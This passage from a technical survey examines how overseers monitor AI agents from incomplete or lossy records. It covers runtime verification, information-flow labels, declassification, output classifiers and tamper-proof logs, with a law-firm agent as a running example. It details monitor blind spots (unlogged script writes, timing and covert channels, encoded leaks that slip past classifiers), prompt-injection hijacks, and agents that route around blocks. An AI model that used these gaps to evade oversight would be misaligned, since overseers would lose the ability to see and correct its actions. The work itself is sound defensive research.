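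Gao and colleagues therefore added WorldAbduct, a method for discovering the hidden rules. It looks for values that changed without a recorded cause, proposes a rule that would explain the change, and tests the rule by trying the relevant actions in a fresh environment. Only rules that pass this test enter the model. With four language models, the share of tasks that agents completed safely was 5–15 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. Much of what the method adds is new evidence from these trials, which the original record lacked. E-Ledger can also request more evidence before it approves an action. But WorldAbduct cannot form a hypothesis about a hidden effect unless a later query or the evaluation of the finished task reveals that effect.

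## What each kind of rule loses when events go missing

A record with gaps can still settle some questions about an agent, depending on the rule. A missing entry can hide a violation of one rule and create a false alarm under another. We assume for now that entries can go missing but that every entry in the record is genuine, so R ⊆ T, where R is the set of recorded events and T is the set of events that occurred.

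### Deleting one entry from the law firm's day

Suppose the firm had added a kernel recorder and merged its output with the harness log, so that one record held all seven effects of the agent's day. Suppose also that a fourth rule said any program the agent starts must end by 6 p.m., and that an eighth entry showed the script ending at noon. The table shows each rule's result with the full record and with one entry missing.

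| Rule | Missing entry | Result from the full record | Result without the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No writes outside the folder | 6. Script's write | One violation | No violation |
| At most ten emails a day | 4. Email to counsel | Two emails | One email |
| Approval before each outside email | 3. Approval for counsel | One unapproved email | Two unapproved emails |
| Approval before each outside email | 7. Email to the unapproved address | One unapproved email | No unapproved email |
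| Every program ends by six | 8. End of the script | All programs ended | One program still running |
| Every program ends by six (on a day when the script never ended) | 5. Start of the script | One program still running | No program still running |

The folder rule is a prohibition. If the record contains a write outside the folder, the agent broke the rule, and no further entry could change that. But the absence of such a write doesn't show that the agent followed the rule, because the entry may be missing.

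The email limit is a budget, and the recorded total is a lower bound on the number of emails the agent sent. Eleven recorded emails are enough to prove a violation, but an agent with nine recorded emails may have sent fifty. The missing entry doesn't change the verdict on this day, because the agent was far below its limit.

In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) call a violation "monotone-witness" if some finite set of events establishes it and no additional event can undo it. A single write outside the folder is such a set, and so are any eleven emails on one day. According to *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026), a monitor that finds a violation of this type is right even if other events are missing, but a monitor that finds none is right only if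 the system can certify that the record for the period is complete, with no gap in the event numbers, no entries dropped from a full queue and no events out of order. The certificate covers only events that reached protected storage, not those a device lost earlier.

The approval rule is more fragile. It is violated when the agent sends an email without approval, and an incomplete record can prove that the email was sent but not that approval was never given. Neither verdict is reliable when entries may be missing. If the approval entry is missing, the monitor wrongly reports that the agent sent counsel an unapproved email. If the entry for an unapproved email is missing, the monitor reports no violation.

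Rules about order have this problem when they require something to have happened earlier. Schneider's rule, by contrast, forbids sending a message after reading a file. A violation consists of two events that both happened, so a record that contains them in that order proves it.

The rule about ending programs is a completion rule, like "every opened session must be closed", and it too can produce both false alarms and missed violations. The monitor reports a program that has already stopped if its end is missing from the log, and overlooks one that is still running if its start is missing. A program cannot end without having started, so the overseer can infer from an end without a start that an entry is missing. The overseer cannot infer this from an approval without an email, because the agent may have had no reason to send one.

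Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, attribute such false alarms to a convention in ordinary monitoring software, which treats a fact missing from the trace as false. In their example, a rover inspects barrels in a nuclear facility and must not return to base unless it detects gamma radiation. If the trace contains a return to base but no entry for gamma radiation, a standard monitor reports a violation, even if the sensor failed to register radiation that was present. Ferrando and Malvone replace each fact with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false", and if an event contains neither, the monitor treats the fact as unknown. Someone has to specify which facts the monitor cannot observe reliably. The convention of treating missing facts as false also caused the false alarms on AgentDojo.

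The firm can make either verdict of the approval rule reliable by keeping one complete record. If it records every approval, every alarm is correct, even if some emails are missing. A complete record of emails makes every clean result correct, even if some approvals are missing. For the fourth rule, a complete record of ends makes the alarms reliable, and a complete record of starts makes the clean results reliable. An overseer who can keep only one complete record should therefore first decide whether reliable alarms or reliable clean results matter more.

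Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, call a verdict trustworthy if it is certain to be correct despite a given kind of change to the trace. They prove that if one such change, such as the loss of an event, can never make a type of verdict wrong, then any number of those changes can't either. They also found that many of the most common rules can be monitored over unreliable channels in this sense.

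### A record that captures 95% of events

Suppose the record captures each event independently with probability c = 0.95. It then misses a single forbidden write with probability 1 − c, or 5%, and misses all of n forbidden writes with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. For three writes, that is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. Repeated violations therefore make up for missing events when an overseer only wants to know whether the agent ever broke the folder rule. If the overseer needs all three writes, perhaps to undo them, the record contains them in about 86% of cases (0.95³).

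Rules against longer patterns miss more violations. If a violation consists of ten events that are harmless one by one, the monitor needs all ten to recognise it. The record contains all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The web-testing contract of David and colleagues sets a budget of 10,000 requests. If the monitor counts only the 95% of requests that are recorded, the agent has made 10,000 / 0.95 ≈ 10,526 requests on average when the count reaches the limit, with a standard deviation of about 24. The monitor can then refuse all further requests if it still receives every one and only its counter drops some. But if the missing requests bypassed the monitor, one in twenty later attempts still succeeds and the total keeps rising. The engagement letter limits "mediated" requests, so requests that bypass the monitor would not count towards the limit, although the client's server still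 has to answer them.

An operator who knew c could compensate by lowering the limit. If the limit is set at 9,450 recorded requests, there is about a 99% probability that the true total is at most 10,000 when the recorded count reaches it. This works because independent losses average out over thousands of events.

Under the approval rule, the monitor misses an unapproved email 5% of the time. It raises a false alarm about an approved email when the record contains the email but not its approval, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. Agents usually send many more approved emails than unapproved ones, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose the firm's agent sends 1,000 emails, each with its own approval, and five without approval. The monitor would raise about 48 false alarms and five correct ones, so about one alarm in eleven would be real. After checking the first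 few dozen alarms, staff might well stop checking.

These errors come in clusters because the firm's rule lets one approval cover all later emails to the same address. If that approval is missing from the record, all those emails look unapproved.

### Losses that are not independent

The small probabilities above come from multiplication, which is valid only if the losses are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that methods which assume independence can severely underestimate the risk when an agent chains tools. Their warning is about unreliable classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to unreliable recorders. Suppose the record misses each of three forbidden writes with probability 5%, and the overseer does not know how the losses are related. The probability that the record misses all three can then be anything from 0 to 5%. The upper limit is 400 times the probability for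 independent losses. It applies if, for example, the recorder fails for one hour in every twenty and the script makes all three writes within the same hour. With the same 5% loss rate, the probability of recording a whole ten-event pattern can be anything from 50% to 95%.

Even these wide ranges need a reliable loss rate for each individual event. Solko-Breslin and colleagues estimate failure rates by running a tool on test cases with known answers and computing an upper confidence limit. By their formula, a recorder that missed none of 100 test effects would have a loss rate of at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. But the limit holds only for effects like those in the test. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also have to assume that an attacker cannot influence when a tool fails.

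A coverage figure usually gives less than this, because it averages over all of an agent's effects. Suppose that in one month the document agent causes 2,000 effects, 1,900 through tool calls and 100 through scripts, and that the firm's log records all the tool-call effects and none of the script effects. Coverage is still 95%, but the log misses every write that a script makes outside the folder, so repeated writes no longer raise the chance of detecting at least one.

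Two short formulas show why the average is uninformative. Let r range over the routes by which an agent can cause effects, and let c(r) be the capture rate on route r. Let w(r) be the share of all effects that take this route and b(r) the share of all violations that do. Then

coverage = Σ w(r) · c(r)

probability of missing a violation = Σ b(r) · (1 − c(r))

The two are linked only if violations take the same routes as other effects, in the same proportions, so that b(r) = w(r), and there is often reason to expect otherwise. For example, the firm's file tool may refuse paths outside the folder, so nearly all forbidden writes come from scripts. If scripts account for 5% of effects but 80% of violations, a log that omits only scripts has 95% coverage but misses 80% of the violations. Blocking can make the mismatch worse, since agents that are refused may look for another way to finish the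 task, as they did in a study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed.

A coverage percentage alone therefore can't support a guarantee. It measures the share of an agent's effects that were recorded during some period, but a guarantee has to hold for whatever the agent does next, including a violation by the worst-recorded route. An overseer needs the capture rate of each route, and the guarantee can be no better than the lowest rate. For example, a record with 60% coverage can settle the folder rule if it includes every file write, while one with 99.9% coverage can't if the missing 0.1% consists of writes by scripts.

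Missing events also weaken budget rules. When events were lost independently, the agent had exceeded its limit of 10,000 requests by about 5% by the time the count reached 10,000. If requests made by scripts are never counted, the agent can exceed the limit by any amount, and lowering the permitted count does not prevent this.

### Monitors that keep track of their losses

Runtime verification researchers have designed monitors for incomplete traces, mostly for use with unreliable networks or overloaded computers. These monitors all need some information about the loss.

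One approach is to keep partial information about the missing events, such as how many there were. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) starts from the rule that a program going through a collection item by item must not fetch the next item after the collection has changed. Write c for the start of the process, n for fetching the next item and u for an update. The sequence c n n u n breaks the rule at its last event. Suppose the recorder drops the second and third events but counts them, so the monitor receives c 2 u n. The missing events could be any of four pairs, but the sequence ends in u n in every case, so the monitor can still report a violation. If the recorder had dropped the last two events instead, the monitor would have received c n n 2. The missing pair could then be n n, which is harmless, so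 the monitor could not report a violation.

In general, Kushwaha et al.'s monitor tracks every possible state, as Bollig's does, and reports a violation only if all of them are violations, so it never raises a false alarm. They prove that no other monitor that avoids false alarms can catch more violations. They can also build a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a violation is possible, which misses no violations but raises many false alarms.

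To use either monitor, an engineer must supply a loss model, which states which events can disappear and what trace, if any, they leave. For the firm's approval rule, the result depends entirely on this model:

- If only emails can disappear, the monitor correctly reports every unapproved email in the record and misses the rest.
- If approvals can disappear without a trace, the monitor never reports anything, because every email might have had an approval.
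- If any event can disappear but the recorder counts the losses, the monitor can report an unapproved email as long as the count was still zero when the agent sent it.

If the recorder counted lost events by type, the email limit could still be checked exactly, because that rule needs only a total. The counts would not be enough to check the approval rule. If one approval and one email were missing, the counts would not show which came first or whether they concerned the same address.

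Kushwaha and his co-authors tested their monitor in simulation on 26 rules from a public database, using short random sequences of events. With light losses, the monitor processed about 85% of the events and caught between 60% and about 95% of the violations, depending on the rule. With heavy losses, it processed about 54% of the events and caught between 15% and about 70%. It raised no false alarms. So even when losses are random, a monitor that processes the same share of events can catch far more violations of some rules than of others. Real programs do not produce events at random, so these percentages are a poor guide to how the monitor would perform on any particular system.

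Some rules can't be fully monitored even with a perfect record. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, argue that a monitor can still be worth running for them. One of their formulas can be read as requiring an agent's first action to start either a single job, which must eventually end in a report, or a standing job, which must keep producing backups forever. The monitor can return "satisfied" when a single job's report arrives, but if the agent starts a standing job, no finite trace can show whether the agent has met the rule. Ferrando and Cardoso's partial monitor checks whether it can still reach a verdict from its current state, and if it can't, it stops and frees its resources.

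Ferrando and Cardoso assume that every event arrives, but the same check is useful when events go missing. Kushwaha and his co-authors prove that a rule remains monitorable under a given loss model exactly when the monitor can still reach the state in which a violation is certain. The approval rule fails this check if approvals can go missing undetected. The firm could run the check before deploying the monitor, and would then know that the absence of alarms is not evidence that the rule was followed.

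### Knowing where the gaps are

*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses three truth values (true, false and unknown) and includes the gaps in the trace. The monitor begins with a single unknown interval from time 0 onward. When it receives an event from time 3, it splits the interval into an unknown interval before time 3, the event, and an unknown interval after it. If later information shows that nothing happened before time 3, the monitor removes the first interval.

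Basin and his co-authors give the example of a bank's rule that a customer who makes a transaction of $2,000 or more must make no other for three days. If the monitor receives a large transaction and another that the same customer made a day later, it reports a violation at once, even if the messages arrived late or in the wrong order. If it receives only the large one, the verdict stays unknown until the monitor receives confirmation that the customer made no other transaction in the following three days. Basin and his co-authors prove that filling a gap never overturns a verdict of true or false. The method makes no assumption about how many messages go missing, but a verdict of "satisfied" for a prohibition requires positive information that an interval was empty.

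Sequence numbers can show a monitor whether it has missed an event. If a source numbers its events and the monitor has numbers 41 and 42, nothing from that source happened between them, but if it has 41 and 43, an event is missing. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues point out two cases that numbering alone does not cover. Losing a source's last event leaves no gap, so each source should also report its highest number at regular intervals. And when a source sends nothing, it may have nothing to report, or something may be blocking its messages. The monitor can only set a time limit and treat any longer silence as a failure.

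Kekatos and colleagues tested these measures on four surveillance robots whose missions a language model had planned. They ran the mission without faults, with one lost message and with one robot's messages blocked. Violations involved events from several robots, and a monitor should have reported one on nine occasions. Separate monitors on each robot wrongly gave the all-clear on all nine. A central monitor that did not allow for missing messages did so on three, and one that used numbers, regular reports and time limits did so on none. The regular reports took up only 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per period. When Kekatos and colleagues removed them, the monitor gave a false all-clear in 25 of 72 checks.

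If a collecting station numbers events as they arrive, an event that never arrives leaves no gap in the numbers. No numbering scheme can reveal an effect that never became an event, such as the script's write, which produced no event in the law firm's original log.

### Estimating the missing events

A monitor can estimate what a gap contained if it has the gap's location and a model of how the system behaves. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) illustrates this with a Mars rover that is due to receive a message from mission control every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting autonomously, the next message is a ping with probability 0.9, or an order to go to maximum speed (0.05), stop (0.03) or slow down (0.02). If a message fails to arrive, the rover should most likely carry on as before, but there is a 3% chance that it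 has missed an order to stop.

Later messages can improve the estimate. Under this protocol, mission control sends pings only while the rover is acting autonomously. If the next message is a ping, the missing one must have been a ping too, but if it is an order to return to autonomous mode, the missing one can't have been a ping. Several rovers could also compare what they received in the same half hour.

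The method requires a gap that the monitor can detect, a model of which events can occur in each state, and the probability of each event. The rover's gaps are detectable because its messages follow a timetable. Ancona et al. also describe earlier work in which the monitor created the gaps by recording only part of the time to save computing power, so it could identify the periods it had missed. An unrecorded write by a script leaves no detectable gap. Even where a gap is visible, as with a missing sequence number, an estimate cannot make the verdict certain.

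### Invented and altered events

The cases so far assume that every recorded event happened as recorded. If the log can also contain false events or wrong details, a recorded violation no longer proves that the agent broke the rule. Someone may have added a false entry for the write outside the folder, or the recorder may have attributed a colleague's write to the agent. An error in a single field can make a permitted email look forbidden if counsel's address is recorded incorrectly, or make a forbidden email look permitted if the unapproved address is recorded as counsel's.

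If the network delivers each message twice, a monitor enforcing a budget can count six emails as twelve, so the recorded total is no longer a lower bound on the number sent. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* gives each event a permanent identifier so that the monitor can discard copies before it counts.

A log can contain invented events without any malice. A harness that logs an email when the agent makes the call, rather than when the provider accepts the message, will record some emails that were never sent. Similarly, if a backup command copies nothing but is still logged as a backup, the false entry can hide the fact that the agent deleted data without backing it up.

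Kekatos and colleagues exclude such cases from their main results by assuming that each source is authenticated and reports its own events truthfully. If a source under-reports its activity, they require an independent witness to that activity. The law firm's mail provider could be such a witness for the number of emails sent through its service, since it counts them without relying on the agent's harness.

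## Why disclosure of information is harder to observe than other effects

The mail provider's count can show how many emails the agent sent, but not what they gave away. Suppose a lawyer at the firm approves an email to the lawyer on the other side of a case, about the date of a hearing. The document agent then sends one of two texts:

- The hearing starts on 4 May.
- Client would settle for $2m.

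Each text is 28 characters long. If the agent sends either one to the same address at the same time, the record shows the same recipient, size and time, and neither email breaks any of the firm's three rules. But the second one reveals the client's position in the negotiation. The email only carries the information, so a monitor can record every email sent without detecting any disclosure.

Recording the text as well would separate these two emails, but it would not be enough for a message such as "Could we talk before 4 May?" That message may be a routine question or may show that the client is in a hurry to settle, depending on why the agent chose those words. The path and access mode of a file write are enough to determine whether the agent broke the folder rule. To judge a disclosure, the overseer also needs to know where the information came from, so part of the evidence is in what the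 agent read earlier.

### Declared flows

The contracts of David and colleagues handle disclosure through the flows that each event declares, where a flow is a pair of data class and destination. The monitor checks these flows but never reads the message itself, so it relies on the tool, or on the software that builds the event, to declare the right flows.

If the law firm sets its email tool to declare "case strategy" for every email to the other side, the monitor refuses both texts, and if the tool declares "scheduling", the monitor admits both. To separate them, some component has to work out which class of data each email's text contains. David and colleagues leave this to the deployment. If the answer depends on what the agent has read before, the event needs a label for that history, as it does for the approval rule.

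The framework's guarantees are stated separately for two adversaries. One observes every interaction, including queries, tool calls, timing and responses, as the owner of a hostile website might. The other can plant text for the agent to read but observes only some of the agent's channels. Every provable entry in the table depends on the Effect Observability Assumption.

| What the operator wants to control | Adversary observes everything | Adversary observes a part |
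|---|---|---|
| Scope, permitted effects and budgets | Provable | Provable |
| Declared disclosures | Limited | Provable |
| Meaning of a message's contents | Best effort | Best effort |
| Information hidden in the contents | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Information conveyed by timing | No guarantee | No guarantee |

An adversary who receives every interaction has already learned its contents, so secrecy is lost, but the monitor can still enforce scope by refusing requests to the wrong server. The last row reflects a limit of the contract language, which has no rule about intervals between events. The monitor therefore records the time of each event without checking it.

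### Secrecy as a comparison between runs

The standard definition of secrecy, noninterference, compares runs of a system. Write low(t) for the inputs of run t that are not secret, such as the user's request, and obs(t) for what an outsider observes. The system satisfies noninterference if, for all its runs t and t′,

low(t) = low(t′) ⇒ obs(t) = obs(t′).

Noninterference requires that two runs that differ only in the secret look the same from outside. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) traces this requirement to Goguen and Meseguer in 1982 and to Clarkson and Schneider in 2010. Clarkson and Schneider called requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties. Schneider's earlier monitor judges a single run and stops it just before a violation, but no single run can violate noninterference, because a violation consists of a pair of runs.

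Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of an assistant that proposes meeting times. The user lets it share which slots are free, but not why the others are busy. Suppose a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting in one version of the week and a confidential interview in another, while the free slots stay the same. If the assistant offers Tuesday in one version and Thursday in the other, its choice depends on the hidden reason. Yet each offer names a slot that is free, so a check on either offer alone finds nothing wrong.

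The requirement that Pandey and colleagues use is milder than noninterference because it allows authorised release. It applies only to pairs of runs that agree both on the non-secret inputs and on whatever the agent may reveal, here the free slots. Even so, they prove that a monitor which judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation. For any given run, there could be an agent that always behaves in exactly that way. This agent meets the requirement, since it has no second run that could differ from the first, so an alarm would be false. The monitor therefore cannot raise an alarm on any run.

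As with indistinguishable histories, a more capable monitor does not help. Pandey and colleagues also had nine language models judge an example of such a violation. When the models judged each action separately, they approved almost everything and blocked the violation about as often as a harmless control. They flagged the violation when they received both runs together.

An operator can make this comparison in a test by giving the agent two calendars that differ only in the reasons. The agent's offers also vary by chance, so a single pair of different offers is weak evidence, and the operator needs many runs with each calendar to find out whether the reasons affect the offer. Even if those runs show no effect, the result is provisional. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) points out that in this type of monitoring, the record can grow by a whole new run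 as well as by new events in an existing one. A later run may therefore conflict with an earlier one.

A monitor can avoid comparisons if false alarms are acceptable. For example, it could block every message once the agent has read the reasons for busy slots. That would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from arranging meetings.

Full noninterference has a similar drawback. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that sends its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. The user wants this, but noninterference forbids it because the replies depend on private data. *PACE* therefore uses a probabilistic form of noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim to achieve it.

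### The confinement problem

The definition also leaves open what an outsider can observe. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) examines how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. The program might be someone else's service that processes a customer's confidential data. Lampson included routes that nobody had designed for communication, which he called covert channels.

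A contract can list the ways to write a file because an operating system offers a limited number of them. A list of the ways to convey information would have to include everything outsiders can perceive about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it acts at all. Nobody can show that such a list is complete, so a claim that an agent keeps a secret has to specify the channels it covers. A monitor's record supports the claim only for those channels.

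### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is the main practical answer to this problem. Software labels data when the agent reads it, copies the label to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks the label before any data leaves the system. The check therefore depends on the source of the information as well as its wording.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES on this principle. Each label has two parts. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data, and integrity is either trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. When the agent combines two sources, the software joins their labels. Suppose a partner, an associate and outside counsel may read a brief, while the partner, the associate and the client may read a note. For anything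 derived from both, the readers are

{partner, associate, counsel} ⊔ {partner, associate, client} = {partner, associate}.

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join, which here keeps only the people on both lists. For integrity, a join with untrusted data is always untrusted.

Nobody can reliably determine which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's answer, so the basic method gives the answer the joined label of the whole prompt. Before a tool sends anything, the monitor checks that every recipient is permitted to read it. A separate rule allows consequential actions, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted has influenced them.

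In the law firm's case, the text about the settlement would carry the label of the client's file, and the monitor would block the agent from sending it to the other side. If the agent had read that file before writing about the hearing date, the monitor would block that harmless text too.

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping some data out of the model's prompt. When a tool returns data that would make the prompt's label more restrictive, the software stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then request that a tool send the variable's contents to a given person. If the data needs summarising, a second model with no tools summarises it, and the software stores the summary in another variable. The first model can also open a variable, but its prompt then takes on the variable's label.

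#### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It requires that, for a fixed sequence of actions, changing the secret doesn't change anything an outsider can observe. The agent's choice of sequence may still depend on the secret, so someone who sees which tools it calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the secret. Their model also leaves out timing and message length. Enforcing noninterference would essentially mean forbidding any outward action after the agent has read something secret, which is the rule Lu and colleagues wrote for ClawLess.

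On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, planted instructions took over an ordinary agent in 152 cases. With label checks on, no attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The checks also blocked legitimate work, reducing the ordinary agent's success rate from 75% to 37% in harmless office tasks and from 93% to 20% in tasks on the messaging service Slack. FIDES did better under the same checks, with 59% in office tasks and 48% in Slack tasks. In travel tasks it did worse than the ordinary agent (41% against 73%), because the checks rarely interfered and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES reached 68% in travel tasks.

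These results are better evidence about hijacked agents than about secrecy. Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data in this test, not for confidential data, and most of the failures they describe came from the integrity rule. In May 2026, Microsoft announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework (Microsoft, 2026).

#### A successor for agents that run programs

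FIDES assigns labels to the results of known tools, but a shell command can read any number of files not named in its text. If the firm's script reads the client's file and no component records this, the script's output does not carry the file's label. To observe a disclosure, a monitor must therefore also observe the reads that came before it.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, extend labels to the shell. Several of them also worked on FIDES. Their system, Flowsh, runs each command in a sandbox whose only routes out are files and a network proxy. A recorder in the kernel registers every file that the command or its subprograms open, and the proxy registers every server they contact. The label of command c is then

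ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ labels of the files opened ⊔ labels of the servers contacted.

Flowsh stores this label with every file the command writes, so the label is still available when another session reads the file weeks later. If the recorder misses a file access, Flowsh assigns the most restrictive label possible, because the command might have read anything.

Like Kairos, Flowsh holds back file changes until the policy permits them. The proxy has to check each network request before sending it, because data can't be taken back once a server has received it. Even a request that only fetches a page counts as an outward effect, since the request's address can contain data.

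Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks, three times each, and on 19 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the model's output as soon as the planted text enters its prompt. With no restrictions and no human approvals, the agent completed 94% of the harmless runs, and all 51 attacks that reached the model succeeded. With Flowsh, the agent completed 59% of the harmless runs, and none of 40 attacks succeeded. A simpler system that labelled all shell output as untrusted and confidential also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 35% of the harmless runs. Flowsh restricts a command only for what the command actually opened or contacted, so the difference between 35% and 59% measures the benefit of better observation.

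### How labels spread

Labels accumulate. Each new source can remove readers from the list or turn trusted data into untrusted data, but no ordinary step reverses this. Researchers call the result label creep. The Flowsh results show where it does the most damage:

| Data the task requires | Runs completed with approvals | Runs completed without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
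| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

Tasks in the last row are ordinary. An agent needs both types of data to compare a private project with papers from the web, or to use internal documents to answer emails from outside.

Some of the spread comes from coarse measurement. Flowsh counts a file as read if a program opens it, even if the program reads nothing from it. It gives one label to everything from a server, so all of GitHub counts as a single source. If a command writes a harmless file and then reads a secret one, the harmless file also gets the secret label. Tracking inside each program would be more precise but require separate tools for each programming language.

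A poorly fitting policy can block authorised deliveries along with unauthorised ones. In one test in *APPA* (2026), two policies for FIDES blocked all 30 of each, because neither policy linked each record to the people entitled to receive it.

Dividing the work among several agents helps somewhat, since an agent that never receives a secret keeps its unrestricted label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Connecting agents directly reduced the spread of sensitive labels, because no intermediary picked up labels while passing messages on. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central agent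 raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over direct connections. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, and even the best arrangement did not stop the spread. The share of affected calls is only a proxy for lost work, since many of those calls might still be allowed.

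Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way for an agent running a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. This may be a good tradeoff for many users, but it replaces a guarantee for every run with an error rate measured on a sample.

### What declassification trusts

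A system that can only add restrictions to data eventually has to let someone remove one. Declassification means deciding to release data more widely than its label allows, and every form of it relies on something that the system cannot check from the labels.

Both FIDES and Flowsh can use a rule called robust declassification, which allows confidential data to go to an unlisted recipient as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the agent's decision to send it. The reasoning is that an attacker cannot then have caused the release, so it was probably intentional. This explains why Flowsh completed all 15 runs with trusted, confidential data. The rule relies on the model to interpret the user's request correctly. If the law firm's agent read only trusted files and sent the settlement figure to the other side by mistake, the rule would permit it. Kim and colleagues note that an operator can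 remove this exception, but the agent then needs more approvals and completes fewer tasks.

FIDES can also limit how much an answer reveals. It can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and the policy can then treat the answer as less dangerous than free text. Each answer conveys at most one bit, but n answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so the limit applies to each answer, not to a whole conversation. One bit can also be the entire secret, such as whether the client is willing to settle. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their AgentDojo test because most tasks did not need it.

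A person can make the decision instead. When Kim and colleagues added approvals, Flowsh completed 88% of the runs and made about 1.2 requests per completed task. An unrestricted agent that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe completed 96%, with 6.7 requests per task. The test used an ideal approver that refused exactly the calls an attack had influenced. Real approvers are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Fewer requests may help users stay attentive, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether people decide better with the information Flowsh provides.

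In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) treat the two parts of the label, trustworthiness and confidentiality, differently. Their agent, which extends FIDES, can ask the user to declare a source trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, one declaration replaces ten separate approvals. They considered but rejected a similar option for confidentiality, because whether private data may be shared usually depends on the recipient and the circumstances. A person therefore approves each release.

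Dongol objects that an operator who writes release policies in advance would need a separate one for every task. Pandey and colleagues expect that specifying what a realistic task may reveal can take substantial human judgement. Dongol avoids this work by comparing the assistant with a reference agent that never obeys planted instructions, and permitting whatever the reference agent would reveal. For example, if a planted instruction makes the assistant send the user's calendar, the test permits this when an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the assistant also sends a password reset code, it has leaked information, because no meeting request would have made it do that. The test relies on the original plan, so it accepts a plan that reveals too much by design.

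### Inspecting the text with a classifier

A firm could also have a classifier read every outgoing message and block those that appear to contain secrets. The classifier needs no record of the agent's earlier actions and works with any tool whose messages it can read. It can detect a password or an account number that a label check would miss because nobody labelled the source file. With a little information about the case, it would probably also block the text about the settlement.

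Chen and colleagues find that such scanners can catch literal leaks but are unreliable when the agent summarises the secret, encodes it or spreads it over several messages. In their outage example, labels would still cover the summary because they follow the data however the agent words it.

A classifier's error rate on a set of test messages is weak evidence of its error rate on messages that an attacker has shaped, or on types of secret that the set did not include. Even the combined bound of Solko-Breslin and colleagues is only as reliable as the rates used to calculate it. David and colleagues therefore classify content inspection as best effort. They recommend it as an additional layer that may stop some abuse early and can give an operator reasons for its refusals, but they report no detection rates for it.

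A classifier also cannot overcome the limit that Pandey and colleagues proved, even if it reads every word correctly. The message "Could we talk before 4 May?" contains no secret. A classifier that reads only the message cannot block this question when the client's impatience prompted it without also blocking it when it is routine.

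## Why a tamper-proof log may still be incomplete

Label checks, classifiers and human overseers all depend on a record of what the agent did, and the agent's operator usually keeps that record. Many operators make any later change to a log entry detectable, and some advertise their logs as tamper-proof. This protection is useful, but it covers only entries that some component wrote. The law firm's log, for example, was missing the script's write even though nobody had tampered with it.

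### Coverage, fidelity and integrity

*Auditable Agents* expresses coverage and fidelity as fractions and grades integrity on a separate scale:

coverage = relevant effects with at least one recorded field / all relevant effects

fidelity = average, over the recorded effects, of (needed fields in the log / needed fields)

The law firm's log covers six of seven effects, or about 86%. Suppose the overseer needs both the recipient and the text of each email, but the log contains only the recipient. The two email entries then have half of what the overseer needs and the other four have all of it, so fidelity, which is averaged over recorded effects only, is 5/6, or about 83%. If the harness stopped logging emails altogether, fidelity would rise to 100% while coverage fell to 4/7, or about 57%, so each figure should be read alongside the other.

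Nobody can calculate coverage from the log alone, because the denominator includes effects that the log doesn't record. An overseer who had only the six entries would count six recorded effects out of six known ones.

Integrity has four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries, so a change to one no longer fits the next.
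- Level 3: a digital signature lets outsiders verify the entries without relying on the original system.

If the law firm signed its log, the log would reach level 3, but its coverage would still be 86%. A log with a single entry could also reach level 3, because the scale measures only how well a log protects its entries.

### A field missing from every entry

Low fidelity can do more damage than the average suggests. *Auditable Agents* proves that a policy is undecidable from a log if a field it requires is missing from every recorded step that could help decide it. A verdict needs all the required fields, and those steps together lack one.

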